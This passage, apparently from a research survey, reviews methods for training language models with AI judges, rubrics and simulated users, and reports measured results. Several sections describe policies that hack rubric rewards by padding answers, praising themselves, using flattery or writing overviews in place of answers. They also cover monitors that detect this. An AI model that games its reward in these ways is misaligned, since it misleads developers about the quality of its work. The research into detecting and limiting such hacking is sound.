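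The method requires both datasets to draw their prompts from the same distribution, so human labels on customer-service questions cannot correct a judge's errors on programming. The same judge must also label the pairs that humans labelled. The developer must know or be able to estimate the policy that wrote the human-labelled responses, and that policy must give some probability to every response the other policy can produce, or the ratio is undefined. The theory treats the human labels as the target, so the method does not remove any bias in them.

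Xia and colleagues propose a second method, DIPO, for cases where the Bradley–Terry model fits badly. When people almost always choose the same response, that model can fit their choices only with a very large score gap, and the policy may overfit despite the KL penalty. DIPO estimates the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference model's, subtracts the judge's estimated bias and maximises the result. Under the theory's assumptions, no estimate can be more precise, but this guarantee applies to evaluating a fixed policy, not to training one. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, both methods came close to policies trained on all the available clean labels. Where human labels were unavailable, another model supplied the "clean" ones, so those tests show that the correction can recover a chosen target, but not that the target is what people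 want.

The choice of loss may matter for noisy labels in general. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) produced labels with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In a human evaluation of 250 response pairs, a policy trained on these labels with IPO, the loss behind DIPO, won 76.2% of comparisons against one trained on 50,000 original labels. With DPO, the probe's labels did worse than the originals but better than random ones. The samples were small, but automated tests also found DPO the most sensitive to label noise.

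AI labels can also reduce the need for human labels only so far. *ABC-Align* cites a 2025 proof that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available. A developer training an ordinary model with a stronger judge may need fewer, but a laboratory training its best model has no stronger judge and so still needs many human labels.

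Online training adds a difficulty because most work on prediction-powered inference assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance. In Xia and colleagues' DIPO, the policy writes new responses at every step while the human-labelled sample stays the same. The weights compare the current policy with whichever model wrote the human-labelled responses. As the policy moves away from that model, the weights become more uneven and the correction depends on fewer of the human-labelled pairs.

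## Written criteria scored by a model

When a judge only picks the better of two answers, developers can't see why it chose that answer, so its labels can favor length or flattery without anyone noticing. In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid judges by using a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Nobody can write such a program for medical advice or a research summary, so developers have started using rubrics, whose criteria a model can mark one at a time.

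### From a prompt to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic procedure. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had a language model read a prompt and a reference answer and write a rubric for that prompt, with seven or eight criteria on average. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

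$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, so a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

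One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard dosing formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The table applies the scoring formula to four criteria adapted from the rubric for this prompt. Response A calculates the full dose and recommends it without a warning. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

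| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula correctly | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | not met | met |
| Reward | 3.6 in total | 1.0/3.6 = 0.28 | 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 |

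GRPO would make B more likely and A less likely. If B also included the calculation, its reward would rise to 1, and nothing else it added could change the reward. For example, a false claim about another drug would not lower it, because no criterion mentions other drugs.

A rubric can also reproduce mistakes in its prompt. One science question in the same dataset asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The generated rubric includes an important criterion for explaining how immulcifiers work, so a response that points out the error may score lower than one that treats the word as real.

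Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They got their best results without the formula, by having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's scores without a rubric.

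A smaller experiment helps explain the gain. The team trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained on scores from a judge without a rubric reached 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer, still without a rubric, raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers raised it to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from physicians' own rubrics. Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers reached only 32.0%. About two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9% therefore came from giving the judge a good answer to compare against, and the rest came from the rubric format.

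GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench test, so that test could not show whether the policies had learned to satisfy this particular judge. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, was at most 7%.

### Checklists for following instructions

In work done partly at Apple, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to ordinary requests in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, smaller models wrote responses of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct turned the ways those responses could fail into yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100. Generating a checklist from the instruction alone is simpler, but the checklist may just restate the instruction, and policies trained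 on such checklists did slightly worse on two of three benchmarks.

The same 72-billion-parameter model then scored two responses to each instruction on every question, from 0 to 100. To reduce noise, the team averaged 25 sampled scores. Language models are bad at exact checks such as counting letters, so where a program could answer a question, the team averaged the program's result with the model's score. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score difference on at least one question and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO.

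In one example, the separate questions helped a judge tell a correct response from a bad one. The request was to translate a greeting into Spanish. A judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of words from several languages, while a judge with one gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

The trained policy improved on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which tests detailed instructions, it met 84.1% of requirements, up from 78.1%. Policies trained with two leading reward models got worse on some of the instruction-following tests. But on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, one of those reward models raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.2% to 41.5%, compared with 37.1% for checklists. The claim in the title therefore holds better for detailed instructions than for general chat.

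In the first experiments, policies sometimes hacked the reward by writing an overview of the response instead of the response itself. To counter this, the team added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly, stay on topic and use a suitable tone. With 25 samples per question, judging took 92 hours on eight high-end GPUs, compared with about three hours for training.

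### Kimi K2's self-critique

Developers soon adopted rubrics for their main models. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a complement to checkable rewards, because a correct final answer does not show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. It cites work in which combining rubrics with checkable rewards did better than using either alone.

The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, released in 2025, with two kinds of reward. Programs gave rewards of 1 or 0 for tasks with checkable answers, and K2 judged its own responses on tasks such as creative writing. According to Moonshot's report, quoted in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the company first fine-tuned K2 on "a mixture of open-source and in-house preference datasets" to make it a competent critic. One instance of K2 then wrote responses to a wide range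 of prompts, and another compared them in pairs against written rubrics. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the report, lists core rubrics for the behaviour Moonshot wanted in general and further rubrics written by human annotators. The self-critique therefore relied on people for the preference data and some of the criteria.

Two features of K2's training address weaknesses that later studies examined. According to *Kimi K2 Post-Training*, a tutorial from the cloud provider centron, some rules forbade K2 to open with praise or justify its own answer, which can both sway a judge without improving the response. The tutorial also reports that Moonshot kept updating the critic during training, using tasks with checkable answers. K2 was therefore not trained against a fixed critic, although the critic's accuracy on mathematics may not carry over to judging essays.

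Rubrics also helped select K2's training data. Kimi's announcement of the model describes simulated tasks in which agents use software tools and talk to simulated users. Every task came with a rubric, which a judge used to pick out the good runs for further training.

### What happens when a policy keeps optimising a fixed proxy

A rubric and its judge are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality a developer wants. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can optimise a proxy before the real quality declines. Human labels would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold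 scores.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy before optimisation, so $d$ measures how far training has moved the policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the whole gain has disappeared by $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and is back to zero when $d$ is 7.4. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores, but training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons left proxies little better than chance.

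Simple random noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. On average, a response that scores one point higher on the proxy then has a true score higher by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. Noise makes gains look larger than they are but never turns them into losses, so a falling gold score points to another kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become less like those the proxy was trained on.

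In these experiments, the KL penalty made the policy stop earlier but did not change the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study did not find a precise law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

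### Weak and strong judges of the same rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) looked for the same pattern in rubric rewards. The team was also at Scale AI and included three people who had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and an otherwise identical run used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

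A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the policies' responses against the same criteria as the training judge. The panel's scores were not used in training. Because the prompts, responses and rubrics were the same, any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's came from differences between the judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested each policy on 300 prompts every 25 training steps. They looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

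$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\, N J}{\sum w\, N}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. $N$ is 1 if the criterion newly gains credit, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. If five equally weighted criteria gain credit and the whole panel rejects two of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because one panel member's approval is enough to keep a credit from counting as rejected.

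| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 92% | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate during training | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the new credits from the weak judge in medicine were undeserved. This rate does not measure the false share of the total reward, because it leaves out criteria that the policy met at both tests and counts a borderline criterion as new each time the judge goes from rejecting it to accepting it. Under the strong judge, the rate was low and did not rise.

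The panel's reward for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which used different rubrics and a different grader, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. When the team repeated the weak-judge run in medicine with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 points, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

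Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases and then grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit to a response that met only some of them, although its instructions required all of them. In the bicarbonate example, this would mean crediting a response with "recommends a partial dose and explains why" when it gave no explanation. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

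The reference panel also consists of models, and there is little evidence that it is more accurate than the strong judge. The team compared the panel members and both judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. On a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The strong judge scored within that range, at 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. The experts had graded responses from GPT-4 models that were not trained against these judges, so the comparison does not show whether the panel or the strong judge is more accurate on responses optimised to earn a judge's credit. Some of the strong judge's close agreement with the panel may reflect shared errors. The team also trained each configuration only once.

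### How quickly a policy finds a judge's bias

An ordinary judge has several biases, and nobody can observe the true quality of a response, so it is hard to tell which bias a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds a known bias to the reward. One judge scores a response against the rubric. A second checks for a chosen feature, which earns the response a bonus of 0.5. The features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing and self-praise. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and medical questions.

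The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In medicine, it began using blessings to raise its score at step 68 but self-praise only at step 460. The difference seems to depend on how often the feature already appears in good responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, dividing the odds of the feature in successful responses by its odds in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was 1.02 for blessings and 0.57 for self-praise. When a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, long before the policy exploits it for the bonus. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that a judge's biases towards ordinary features of good answers are the most urgent to remove.

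The harm was substantial in some runs. Without a bonus, training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. The team also built an agent to find when hacking began. It compared early and late responses in the training logs and could not see the separate bonus. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed the hacking in three of those runs.

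### What the criteria leave out

Even a judge that marks every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the original model with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The panel of three models judged their responses to 500 prompts with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

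In ratings made without a rubric on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The overall rating dropped by about one point, compared with more than two under the weak judge, so a better judge roughly halved the decline.

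The size of this reversal depends partly on the models' instructions for judging without a rubric, which were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Completeness and conciseness had separate ratings, but these instructions still work against the kind of response that rubric training produced. A judge with a more neutral prompt, or a doctor, might have objected less. On HealthBench prompts the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

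The decline probably stems from what the rubrics rewarded. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

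Training improved the policy on the criteria that carried most of the weight. The share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and for safety disclaimers alone from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of criteria against errors and unwanted content that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, but these criteria carried so little weight that the decline lowered the average reward by less than 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. The gains on inclusion criteria raised it by more than 13 points.

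Responses that met more inclusion criteria also made more factual claims, and so more false ones, although the share of claims that were false hardly changed. This is consistent with the policy raising its score mainly by writing more. But the evidence is a correlation, and the team did not test whether rubrics with more weight on errors would prevent the decline. HealthBench's physicians put 22.5% of the weight on errors and unwanted content, which may help explain the smaller drop there, but the prompts also differed.

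### Attempts at a remedy

The simplest remedy is to use a stronger judge, which removed most of the judging errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. A stronger judge does not fix gaps in the rubric, and it costs more, which matters because the judge has to score every response in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained their policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 20 times the price, only for occasional checks.

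Another option is to stop training before the quality drops. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a signal for this that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. At each test, the policy writes ten responses to a prompt with the rubric in view. The same policy then calculates how probable those responses would be with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big] \text{ per token}$$

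Here $C$ is the rubric and $y$ is a response written with the rubric in view. The gap is normally negative because the policy is more likely to produce such a response when it sees the rubric. The gap rises toward zero as the policy learns to write that way without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's score did not indicate that training should stop.

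The gap cannot reveal a bad rubric, because its target is a set of responses written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, but judges that were not given the rubric still preferred the original model.

Yang and colleagues tried to make the reward itself harder to exploit. At each training step, their method ignores a random part of the rubric, typically 30% to 50% of the criteria:

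$$\tilde r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j}$$

The value $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ counts at that step and 0 if not. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards are comparable. No criterion counts every time, which makes it harder for the model to raise its reward with a trick that satisfies only one of them.

The intended effect is to give a steadier signal to responses that are better on many criteria. Suppose one response leads its group by 10 points because of a single criterion, while another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, both lead by 5 points on average. But the first response's lead is either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Yang and colleagues offer this reasoning as an intuition rather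 than a proven explanation.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on prompts from outside the training set. Without dropout of scoring criteria, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on science prompts peaked at a score of 67.5%, as graded by Claude Sonnet, and fell to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, nearly all its responses ran to the maximum length, filled with repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical prompts, the same change raised the average from 28.2% to 30.1%.

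Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. The science policy trained with dropout fell 16 points from its peak. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5% would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, so dropout is most useful when a developer cannot run the checks needed to find the peak. Its gains also varied by model size, and each condition had only one run.

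Some tricks still raise the score despite dropout because several criteria measure nearly the same thing. If three criteria reward a clear structure, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping them together, which improved scores further at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's responses lowered the late score on the medical test to 27.0%, compared with 28.2% with no intervention. One plausible reason is that those are the criteria the policy is currently learning to exploit.

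Developers can also change the rubric as the policy changes. *AMARIS* (2026) uses a language model to examine responses during training for signs of hacking, such as stuffing in keywords from the rubric, padding or flattery. The model then decides whether to revise a criterion to close a loophole or make it stricter because the policy now meets it too easily. In principle this could supply the missing penalties, since it is easier to name a fault after seeing it. But a model still writes the new criteria, and models may not be good at writing penalties. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the trained policy scored the same, 37.2%.

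### Whether models can write safe rubrics

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, directly tested models that write rubrics. Each task gives a model some evidence and a question that the evidence cannot answer, so an honest response has to say so. A model writes a rubric for the task, and a second model, Claude Opus 5, writes an answer designed to score well on it. A judge marks this answer and an honest one against the rubric. The rubric fails if an answer that goes beyond the evidence scores at least as well as the honest one.

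One task required an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence provided included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that the drug does not work. The answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while the honest one scored 36.

Across 150 such tasks, the rubrics of eleven models failed between 8% and 26% of the time, and the strongest models generally did best. On 45 of the hardest tasks, the best model's rubrics failed 36% of the time. Instructing models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rates of all three models tested, from 36% to 22% for the best of them, but only one reduction was statistically significant. Rubrics based on a prepared statement of what the evidence allowed never failed on these tasks, so a good rubric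 was possible for every task. Because every task pressed for an unjustified answer, the failure rates do not apply to ordinary prompts. The study did not train a policy on the rubrics, so it shows that loopholes exist but not how soon a policy would find them during training.

The measured failure rates also depended heavily on the model that checked whether an answer went beyond the evidence. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the answers and the judge's scores the same and changed only this checker. The rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. All three checkers had the same written statement of what an honest answer could claim, and the researchers could not determine which was most accurate.

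## Simulated users and rewards for whole conversations

The judges and rubrics in the previous sections score one reply at a time. This works when a request contains everything the assistant needs to know. When information is missing, the best reply may be a question, but a judge that sees only that reply may score it low because it doesn't yet provide what the user asked for.

Suppose a user wants a report in one of two formats, each equally likely, and doesn't say which. An assistant that guesses is right half the time, so its first reply scores 0.5 on average, while one that asks scores 0 on its first reply and 1 on its second. Training on the first reply's score teaches the assistant to guess, although asking would satisfy every user by the second reply. A judge that isn't told which format the user wanted may even give either guess full marks.

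Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, score a reply in *CollabLLM* by the conversations that follow it. They point out that adding up the scores of separate replies is not enough, because a good introduction written in one turn and a good conclusion written in another may not fit together. Questions do not automatically earn a high score. In a post on the project's website, Wu and Galley (2025) explain that repeated questions are inefficient if they make no progress, but that a game of Twenty Questions consists almost entirely of questions. The policy has to learn from each task when asking helps.

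### The hidden goal and the simulated user

Each conversation has a goal that the simulated user knows and the policy does not. Wu and colleagues took these goals from three public datasets. For document editing, the goal is an article from the website Medium. For programming, it is a problem from BigCodeBench, which comes with tests for the finished code. For mathematics, it is a problem from the hardest level of the MATH dataset, which has a known answer.

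GPT-4o-mini plays the user. For document editing, its prompt contains the conversation so far, the complete target article and sometimes a description of the writing task. The prompt tells the model to be vague at first to save effort, show the limits of the user's knowledge, mention personal preferences and make occasional mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge". Before each message, the model notes the assistant's current solution and reasons about how it differs from the goal. It must not copy the article into its messages, and it ends the conversation when it is satisfied or decides the assistant cannot help.

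In one mathematics problem, a point has rectangular coordinates (2, −1, −2), and the assistant must find its new coordinates after one of its spherical angles doubles. The simulated user first asks in general terms how to convert spherical coordinates to rectangular ones and what happens when the angle doubles. It gives the point only in a later message, so the assistant cannot solve the problem by answering the first question alone.

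*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies simulated users as a type of world model, which predicts how a situation changes after an agent acts. In CollabLLM, the reward for a question depends on the simulated user's reply, which is a prediction of how a person would respond. The simulated user can find the answer to many questions in the target article, but a person with only a rough idea of what to write may often have no answer. Clarifying questions may therefore help more reliably in training than in use.

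### The multiturn-aware reward

Let $x$ be the conversation up to the user's latest message, $y$ the policy's reply, $f$ the turns that follow and $g$ the goal. The multiturn-aware reward is the average score of the conversations that continue from the reply:

$$\mathrm{MR}(y \mid x, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[\,R(x, y, f \mid g)\,\big]$$

The score of a whole conversation $t$ has three parts:

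$$R(t \mid g) = S(t, g) \;-\; \min\big[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{tokens}(t),\, 1\big] \;+\; J(t)$$

The first part, $S$, measures task success in the final document, code or answer. For documents it is BLEU, which here measures how many short word sequences the document shares with the original article. For code it depends on test results, and for mathematics on whether the final answer is right.

The second part is a penalty for the text the user has to read and write. For code and mathematics, the penalty per token, $\lambda$, is 0.0005, so 400 tokens reduce the reward by 0.2 and the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. For documents, Wu and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.0001 because long articles would otherwise reach the maximum too easily. The third part, $J$, is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

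Averaging over every possible continuation is impossible, so the team samples three from each reply. In each sample, the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for at most two further turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply. This limit is called the window, $w$. Three samples give only a rough estimate. Suppose one reply leads to working code in 60% of continuations and another in 40%. If task success alone decided the ranking, the worse reply would rank higher 18% of the time, and the two would tie 28% of the time.

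Wu and colleagues describe the reward as an estimate of a reply's causal effect on the conversation. The simulation keeps the earlier conversation fixed and varies only the reply, so any difference in average scores comes from the reply, apart from sampling noise. However, the simulated user is GPT-4o-mini, and people may react differently.

The reward also depends on which model writes the assistant's later replies. During online training, the current policy writes them, so a question gets a low reward if the policy can't use the answer. The same question may get a higher reward later in training, once the policy has improved.

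### A clarifying question, step by step

In the paper's main example, a user asks for a Python function that uses the NLTK library to tokenize a text file (split it into words). Response A is complete code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation and stopwords (common words such as "the"), none of which the user requested. Response B contains questions about which version of NLTK the user has, which tokenizer to use and whether to handle errors, with a note that punctuation will be left in unless the user says otherwise.

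After response A, the simulated user corrects some of the assumptions, but the final code still fails because the stopwords are missing. After response B, the user asks for basic word tokenization with simple error handling, and the resulting code passes every test.

The scores below are illustrative, but they favour the same response at each step as Wu and colleagues report.

| | Response A: code at once | Response B: questions first |
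|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the reply alone | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Task success of the reply alone | 0 | 0 |
| Full score with no further turns | 0 − 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.20 | 0 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Average full score after two further turns | 0 − 0.50 + 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.67 − 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.17 |

The helpfulness judge favours response A even though the judge's prompt includes the user's intent, probably because its criteria call for "actionable, relevant, and sufficient information". In the last row, two of B's three simulated conversations end in working code, compared with none of A's.

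B's final lead is 1.27 points, of which 0.67 comes from working code, 0.40 from the interactivity judge and 0.20 from shorter conversations. If none of B's conversations had produced working code, B would still have led by 0.60 points. The formula can therefore reward questions that don't help with the task, as long as the judge scores them highly and the conversation stays short.

### From scores to a trained policy

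To create data for offline training, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the assistant. At each turn, it wrote several replies, which the team ranked by multiturn-aware reward. A higher-ranked and a lower-ranked reply formed a preference pair. The team then added the chosen reply and the first simulated turn after it to the conversation, and repeated the process until the conversation ended. This produced 500 conversations per task, each about five turns long. The chosen replies had a clearly higher average reward than the rejected ones on code (0.49 against 0.21) and mathematics (0.86 against 0.55), but the difference was small on documents (0.31 against 0.25).

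They used this data to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one to imitate the chosen replies and then with PPO, the other on the preference pairs with DPO and then with online DPO. In both online stages, the policy took part in the simulated conversations, so the rewards reflected its current behaviour. A later implementation, which the paper's first author helped write for the training library verl, uses GRPO instead. verl's *Recipe* (2025) gives accuracy and interactivity a weight of 1 each and subtracts 0.0001 for every token.

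### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues compared their models with the original Llama and with a "proactive" version prompted to ask clarifying questions. They also ran a study with 201 people and a test on ambiguous questions, but the results below all come from conversations with GPT-4o-mini.

| | Documents (BLEU) | Code (pass rate) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
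| Proactive prompt | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| Relative gain, online DPO over proactive prompt | 5.1% | 18.2% | 32.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is the average of the three relative gains in the last row. In absolute terms, online DPO added 1.8 BLEU points on documents, 2 percentage points on code and 4 on mathematics. The relative gain on mathematics is large mainly because the baseline was low. Correct answers rose from 25 to 33 out of 200 problems. If the two results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Both models answered the same problems, so a paired analysis could be more precise.

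The prompt alone achieved 2.8 of the 4.6 points that online DPO gained over the original Llama on documents, 1.7 of the 3.7 on code and 1.5 of the 5.5 on mathematics. However, Wu and colleagues note that the prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

The effect of online training varied by method and task. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 0.4 points on documents, 0.7 on code and 1.0 on mathematics. PPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.3 points on documents and 2.3 on code but scored 0.5 lower on mathematics. The online models also received more training in total, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of fresh responses.

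Online DPO shortened the assistant's side of the conversation compared with the proactive prompt, from 2,180 to 2,000 tokens on documents, from 1,510 to 1,310 on code and from 2,900 to 2,370 on mathematics. Interactivity, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 62 to 92 on documents, from 34 to 52 on code and from 46 to 60 on mathematics, an average relative gain of about 44%. The paper's headline gain is 46.3% because its figure for mathematics matches a comparison with the original Llama, which scored 44, rather than the prompted version, which scored 46.

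To test whether looking ahead matters, the team trained models for document editing with six different rewards. Three scored only the immediate reply, using its helpfulness, its task success or the full formula with no further turns. The others were multiturn-aware rewards with windows of one, two and three turns. Longer windows generally gave better results, and the team chose two turns to balance performance against computation.

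Document quality varied little across the six rewards, though, with Wu and colleagues reporting BLEU scores between about 36.5 and 37.3. Even the lowest score is above the proactive prompt's 35.0, so most of the gain on documents apparently did not depend on looking ahead. Some of it may have come from imitating GPT-4o, which wrote the offline data. The choice of reward had more effect on interactivity and on conversation length, which ranged from about 1,840 to 2,190 tokens. The team did not run the same comparison on code, where looking ahead might matter more because a missing detail can make every test fail.

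### Interactivity as both reward and measure

The interactivity gain is the largest of the headline results and the hardest to interpret, because training also rewarded the policy for interactivity. Wu and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge in their evaluation but do not name the model that scored interactivity during training. In the verl version, the developer chooses the judge.

If the same model supplied the training reward and judged the evaluation, the gain shows mainly that training raised the reward it optimized. If the judges were different models, the gain shows that the policy also satisfied a second judge, though the two may share biases. The evaluation prompt gives the highest mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a policy can raise its score by asking more of them, and the judge does not have to check whether the answers improved the result.

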